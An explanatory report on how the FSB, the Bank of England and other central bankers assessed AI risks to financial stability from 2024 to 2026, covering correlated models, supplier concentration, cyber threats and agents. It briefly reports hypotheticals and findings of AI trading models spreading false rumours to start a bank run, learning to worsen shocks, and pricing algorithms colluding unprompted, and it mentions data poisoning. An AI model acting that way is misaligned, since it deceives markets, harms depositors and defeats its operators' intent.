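Correlated behaviour is hard to see from inside any one firm. For example, ten banks might own the same bond and each use a model with a 10 per cent chance in any year of producing a false sell signal. The chance that all ten banks sell in the same year because of such errors is one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰) if the errors are unrelated, but one in ten if the banks all use the same model.

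On average one bank a year sells in either case, and each bank's risk stays at 10 per cent. A microprudential supervisor, who examines banks one at a time, would find no difference. The danger is visible only to a macroprudential supervisor, who examines the whole system. In the FSB's words, a shock to firms with the same models and data could affect them "as if [they] were a single institution".

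Firms can end up with similar models because they copy each other, few models are good enough, or a model improves as more firms use it. They may not know their models are similar, since suppliers often keep training data secret. Most large language models share a basic design, and many are trained on the same collections of web pages. A bank that adapts one with its own data is still using the same underlying model.

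Open models therefore solve only part of the problem. If twenty banks run the same open model on their own computers, no supplier's outage can stop them all, but they may still all decide to sell at the same time.

The FSB applied this reasoning to lending and insurance as well as trading. Lenders with similar models may reject the same applicants, who then cannot borrow elsewhere, and may all cut credit at once in a downturn. Companies also increasingly use software to manage their cash. If that software automatically moves deposits in response to news, a bank could lose much of its funding before its managers have met.

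The FSB warned that if firms all used "kill switches" on their automated systems during a crisis, they could deepen it, because the switches would also remove buyers from the market. The RBI's 2026 guidance asks banks to make sure people can suspend or deactivate AI systems. This is sensible for each bank, but a supervisor would also need to know what would happen if many banks did it at the same time.

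AI could also make markets more diverse if it helps investment firms design strategies for individual clients. Using language models to draft documents would have little effect on markets. The FSB suggested that transparency rules and circuit breakers, which pause trading after sharp price moves, could limit the damage. Circuit breakers do not stop lenders from all tightening credit at once.

### Cyberattacks, opaque models and misaligned systems

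The FSB expected generative AI to make cyberattacks cheaper, more frequent and more convincing. Researchers had already shown that language models could carry out successful attacks on their own. Attackers can also target AI systems themselves. They can poison training data, the danger Malhotra later described, or manipulate a model to extract confidential information. In a survey that both the BIS and the FSB cited, most central bank cyber experts expected generative AI to bring more benefits than risks. But the FSB thought attackers might gain more at first, because they can adopt new tools less cautiously than banks.

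The FSB shared Das's concern about models whose results nobody can explain. It added that a bank may struggle to find independent experts who understand a complex model well enough to challenge it. A bank also can't check the data behind a model it has bought if the supplier won't disclose them. These weaknesses matter most in a crisis, when models are more likely to be wrong and there is less time to find out why.

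The FSB went further than Das on misaligned systems, meaning AI that does not work as intended or within the law. In its hypothetical example, an AI told only to maximise profit could bet against a bank's shares and then spread false rumours to start a run on it. The FSB had stronger evidence on collusion, from experiments in which pricing algorithms repeatedly learned to keep prices high without communicating with one another. A rule against secret agreements would be hard to apply to these algorithms because they do not make any agreement.

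### The FSB's requests to regulators

The FSB could not say how serious these vulnerabilities were, because regulators had only occasional and partial data on who used AI and for what. Voluntary surveys, mostly of larger firms, suggested that AI was widespread. In a US government survey from June 2024, 4.7 per cent of all firms were using it to produce goods or services, and the share in finance was higher but below 6.7 per cent. The surveys measured different things, and neither kind showed whether a bank could keep operating if its AI stopped working.

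The FSB wrote that it, other standard-setting bodies and national authorities "may wish to" close the gaps in data, check whether existing rules cover the vulnerabilities, and improve their own ability to supervise AI. In the report's conclusion, which is more detailed than its summary, the FSB suggested regular surveys, more contact with AI developers, and involving data and privacy regulators. It also asked authorities to consider whether their rules treat banks and fintechs evenly.

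The third request may be the hardest to meet, because most regulators in a survey of 64 financial regulators reported lacking data science skills. The FSB thought existing rules already dealt with many of the risks, so it mainly asked regulators to find out more before writing new ones.

### What regulators could see a year later

The FSB returned to the first request in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, published on 10 October 2025 after South Africa's G20 presidency asked for the report. The FSB had surveyed its members and received 28 replies, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Most respondents collected some data on AI, but fewer than half did so every year and none did so more often. They also disagreed on what to count. Some firms that bought a model and then modified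 it reported it as an outside product, while others reported it as their own.

Regulators had made the most progress on dependence on suppliers, since many already had outsourcing rules, but the FSB found little sign that they had examined in depth how easily banks could switch suppliers. Very few collected any information on correlated behaviour.

The FSB reported little evidence so far that AI-driven correlations had affected markets, but this is only mildly reassuring because so few regulators were looking. It suggested counting how many firms use each popular model as a rough indicator. It also cited a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volumes and price swings changed during ChatGPT outages. The finding suggests that some investors relied on the chatbot, but not that it led them to make the same trades. The FSB could not identify any specific indicators for misaligned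 systems.

The supply chain had changed in the meantime. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap, capable open model, and six of the 25 top-ranked language models on one public leaderboard in July 2025 had open licences. There were also modest signs of more competition in chips. But the large technology companies were combining chips, cloud services and models into packages that made it harder for customers to leave. The FSB described the chain using a framework from a March 2025 BIS paper by Gambacorta and Shreeti, which adds training data and finished applications to those three levels. A bank might choose from dozens of applications and still depend on the same few companies at the other levels of the chain.

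### Twelve practices for banks

In June 2026 the FSB moved from advising regulators to advising firms, proposing 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI (FSB, 2026). Four cover governance of the whole organisation, six cover the development and use of AI systems, and two cover cyber, technology and supplier risks. The subjects include explainability, data governance and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026).

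The practices are not an international standard, and the FSB said it did not intend to prescribe how firms should adopt AI.

The draft, which contained the FSB's main advice to banks, came out as concern about cyberattacks was growing, partly because of Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. Cyber risk had become the most urgent of the four vulnerabilities the FSB identified in 2024. However, the FSB said it had not developed the practices to deal with the recent risks from frontier models, the most capable AI systems, although some of the practices would help.

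The practices are also meant mainly for the boards and managers of individual firms, although they encourage firms and supervisors to share information. A bank could follow all 12 and still not know how many of its competitors use the same model. The RBI's guidance has the same limitation.

By October, the FSB was treating AI as a current risk to the financial system. In an August letter to the G20, Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair and governor of the Bank of England, warned about both frontier AI and a possible disorderly fall in markets (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). On 12 October, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reported that the FSB had listed AI among its main concerns, alongside private credit and volatile government bonds. The final guidance, still with 12 practices, followed within days (Lai, 2026,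 *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*).

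## The Bank of England and other central bankers

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, devoted a whole speech to AI in Hong Kong on 31 October 2024, two weeks before the FSB published its report. Das had given the subject one paragraph in New Delhi earlier that month. In *Engaging with the machine*, Breeden (2024) asked where AI might outgrow Britain's existing rules.

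### Five features of AI models

Breeden began by noting that AI models can change as they learn from new data, so their behaviour may drift from what the firm intended. A trading model designed to make money might learn to profit by making a market shock worse. For instance, if it has already bet on a share falling, further selling makes the bet pay more. It might also learn to collude with another firm's model without anyone at either firm asking for it.

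The second feature she described was that the models are hard to explain. She asked how a bank would check a model that rated sub-prime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records, as low-risk. The rating might be an error, or it might reflect a real pattern that analysts had missed. The example was pointed because losses on American sub-prime mortgages set off the financial crisis of 2007–08, after conventional models had rated many securities built from them as safe.

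The range of data makes this harder. Developers train the largest models on huge collections from many sources, and Breeden thought it extremely difficult to know whether these included poor or biased data. A bank that cannot explain a result also cannot trace it to the data responsible.

She expected firms to settle on a few common models because building one costs so much. This would create both the concentration risk Das had raised and the correlated behaviour the FSB described two weeks later.

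Finally, the models can act autonomously and could make decisions that no senior manager understands or directly answers for. Breeden conceded that human decisions can be opaque too, but said "a person can be held to account".

The first of these features was the least common. In a survey published three weeks later, automated decisions by models that change as they learn made up only 2 per cent of AI uses. Most of the systems British firms had installed were more like conventional software than like the trading model in Breeden's example.

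### What British firms reported in 2024

A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, received replies from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75 per cent of the firms were using AI, up from 58 per cent in 2022. They most commonly used it to improve internal processes, strengthen cybersecurity and detect fraud. Firms rated 62 per cent of their uses as low in materiality, meaning that these uses had little effect on important decisions or the firm's finances.

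Riskier uses were less common. Breeden reported that 16 per cent of firms used AI to assess credit risk and 11 per cent used it for algorithmic trading, though more firms planned to start within three years.

The top three suppliers of models accounted for 44 per cent of those that firms named, up from 18 per cent in 2022. The top three suppliers of cloud services accounted for 73 per cent. The survey asked each firm to list its three main suppliers of each kind, so these figures show how often firms named a supplier, regardless of how heavily they depended on it.

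Some decision-making was automated in 55 per cent of uses, but only 2 per cent of uses were fully autonomous. In her speech, Breeden had said that about half of the automated cases were completely automatic and the rest involved some human intervention. The figures may differ because simple automation can be completely automatic without counting as autonomous. For example, a filter that blocks any card payment above a set risk score needs no human approval but involves very little decision-making.

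Only 34 per cent of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46 per cent said they partly understood it. The Bank of England attributed this largely to models bought from outside. Yet 81 per cent of firms using AI had some way to explain its results. One popular method, based on Shapley values, estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction. For a refused mortgage, it measures how the score changes when the applicant's income is added to different combinations of the other information, then averages those changes. This can show a lender that income mattered more than existing debts, but not whether the model was right to weigh them that way.

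Das had asked institutions to settle liability in advance, but many British firms appeared to have divided responsibility for AI, making it less clear. Although 84 per cent of firms using AI had someone accountable for their overall approach to it, most firms named three or more people or bodies as accountable.

### Rules that apply to any technology

British regulators took a technology-agnostic approach, in which firms had to meet the same standards for data, models, management and resilience whatever technology they used. Breeden thought this had worked well so far. Regulators did not have to predict how the technology would develop, and firms had adopted AI cautiously. Many firms had also told regulators that they saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely. Their responses are good evidence that the rules did not hold AI back, but little evidence of whether the rules controlled the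 risks.

She saw no need yet to change the rules for individual firms or introduce measures for the whole system. But she warned that risks are hard to deal with once a technology is widely used. If regulators were unprepared, they might have to choose between tolerating a threat to stability and banning something useful.

One possible change concerned Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives personally responsible for parts of a firm's business. They can defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable steps to prevent a failure, but the guidance on reasonable steps dated from before autonomous systems were widespread. Most firms that had responded to an earlier consultation wanted clearer guidance but were wary of giving one executive specific responsibility for AI. Breeden left open whether an executive should have that responsibility. Such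 an executive would have a strong incentive to ask hard questions, but the appointment might also give the head of lending an excuse when a lending model went wrong.

Breeden also wanted to know whether stress tests could show how trading models affect one another. She was concerned about trades that many firms make with borrowed money. A fund with £10 million of its own and £90 million of borrowing, all invested in bonds, would lose half its own money if the bonds fell by 5 per cent. To return to its original ratio of assets to capital, it would have to sell £45 million of bonds. Other funds whose models had made the same trade would also be selling, and the price would fall further.

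An ordinary stress test gives banks a scenario, such as a recession, and checks whether their capital would survive it. The test Breeden had in mind would look for models that make the scenario worse by responding to each other. It would be much harder to run, because a supervisor would need to know how the models behave at hedge funds and other non-banks as well as at banks.

She raised a legal risk that Das had not. If courts ruled after several years that automated decisions had been unlawful, firms might owe compensation to very large numbers of customers. If many lenders had used the same model, they could all owe compensation at the same time.

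To follow these questions up, the Bank was setting up an AI Consortium of private firms and outside experts.

### Critical third parties

Das left it to banks to manage their dependence on technology companies. British authorities had already accepted that a bank has limited control over its suppliers. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which monitors risks to the whole financial system, recommended direct oversight of the most important suppliers. Parliament created the legal powers in 2023, and the detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025.

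The Treasury designates companies as critical third parties, generally on the regulators' recommendation. A designated company's services must matter to many financial firms and be hard to replace quickly. The Bank, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee these companies jointly. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, designation is not the same as authorisation, and the oversight covers only the resilience of the services a company provides to UK financial firms.

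The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026, more than 18 months after the rules. They covered Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On 17 November the Treasury added the asset manager BlackRock, the data company Bloomberg, and three suppliers of payment and financial technology: Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. That made nine, and the government expects the total to remain small (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

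Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By early December the Treasury had designated cloud companies but not companies that mainly develop AI models.

Designating them would still leave a gap that Breeden had identified in 2024. The regime deals with services that fail or are disrupted, but a model can run without interruption and still produce bad results. If a supplier's update led a credit model to underestimate the risk of lending to property developers, banks using it would make bad loans even though the service was fully available.

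Under British rules, the bank is responsible for finding that error. It must make sure that a model it buys meets the same standards as one it has built. Breeden doubted that firms could always do this for the most complex models, since they may not be able to see how a model works or test it thoroughly. She thought that if firms came to use such models heavily for trading or assessing risk, some requirements might have to apply directly to the companies that make the models.

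The designation of BlackRock, whose Aladdin platform provides investment technology to other financial institutions, also shows a limit. If regulators oversee Aladdin's resilience, they can ask how it would recover from an outage, but they would not learn from this whether investors who rely on it are likely to sell the same assets.

### Caution, restraint and cooperation elsewhere

Central bankers elsewhere disagreed more about when to write new rules than about the risks. The European Central Bank's staff article of May 2024, *The rise of artificial intelligence*, was close to Breeden's position. It too described the risks of herding and dependence on a few suppliers, and it allowed for new regulation if existing banking rules could not deal with them.

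Michelle Bowman, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, was more concerned about regulating too much, while Breeden feared acting too late, when firms already depended on AI. In a November 2024 speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman urged regulators to be open to AI and to consider how far existing rules already covered it. She warned that an overly cautious approach could push the technology out of regulated banks. Her view gained influence when she became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in June 2025.

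Pablo Hernández de Cos emphasised cooperation in *Managing AI in banking*, a speech on 17 April 2024. He was then governor of the Bank of Spain and chair of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, and he has led the BIS since July 2025. Cooperation is needed when no single supervisor has authority over a whole arrangement, as when a bank in Madrid runs an American company's model on servers in Ireland.

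### From models to agents

The FPC published its own assessment of AI in April 2025. It chose four areas to watch: AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, operational risks from AI suppliers, and the changing threat of cyberattacks. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a 2026 letter to the Treasury Committee, added that AI was among the subjects supervisors would examine with firms that year.

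*UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that adoption had reached 86 per cent by the next survey, published on 26 October 2026. Some 80 per cent of firms had deployed AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of actions on their own, but only 2 per cent gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. These figures appear in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, which also noted that only about 100 firms had completed the full questionnaire.

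Firms' dependence on outside suppliers had grown most for the AI systems they rated as highly material. Third parties supplied 53 per cent of these systems, compared with 35 per cent in 2024, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Only 24 per cent of respondents reported deep knowledge of the systems they bought, compared with 77 per cent for those they built, and 81 per cent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. These findings strongly support Breeden's doubts about whether banks can check other companies' models. They also suggest that Indian lenders may struggle to validate the models they buy, which the RBI now expects them to do themselves.

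Breeden returned to the subject at the end of June 2026, at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. Her most immediate concern was now cyberattacks. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, said that AI was finding many software flaws, and that the whole financial sector and its suppliers had to fix them quickly. Releasing a fix is also risky, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not yet installed it. Open models might be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so attackers could soon have similar tools.

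Installing fixes in a hurry can also cause outages, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024. Breeden therefore wanted authorities to plan for several firms failing at once. She asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services during an attack, as under a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022, and whether important firms should be able to rebuild their systems from empty machines. Either requirement would be expensive.

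The trading stress tests she had suggested in 2024 had become an experiment, with the Bank, the BIS Innovation Hub and Germany's Bundesbank simulating a market of AI agents to find out which design features lead to herding. She also raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading. This would avoid the one-sided selling that the FSB feared from firms' own switches, but nobody could sell while the market was closed, including investors who urgently needed cash.

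Agents that shop for consumers raise more ordinary problems. An agent told to refill the fridge might order forty litres of milk. Breeden said regulators and industry would have to work out how customers give consent and who is liable for a mistaken or fraudulent purchase.

Breeden was also less confident in technology-agnostic rules than she had been in Hong Kong. The rules had not been written with autonomous agents in mind, and she thought it unrealistic to rely on a human to check everything an agent does. She suggested that maintaining accountability might require more sophisticated arrangements. By 2026, she was preparing for a financial system in which AI would often act first, whereas Das had wanted it to assist with important decisions.

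In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the FPC said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and when they interact. It considered cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability than it had in July. It was also worried about the complex and opaque ways investors were financing AI companies, a danger that would remain even if no bank used AI.

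In September 2026, Bailey called on governments to do more testing of frontier models before companies release them, as Lyon (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*. Such tests could find dangerous abilities that individual banks lack the access and expertise to look for. They would be less useful for predicting what happens when many banks give the same model similar instructions, because that depends on how the banks use it.
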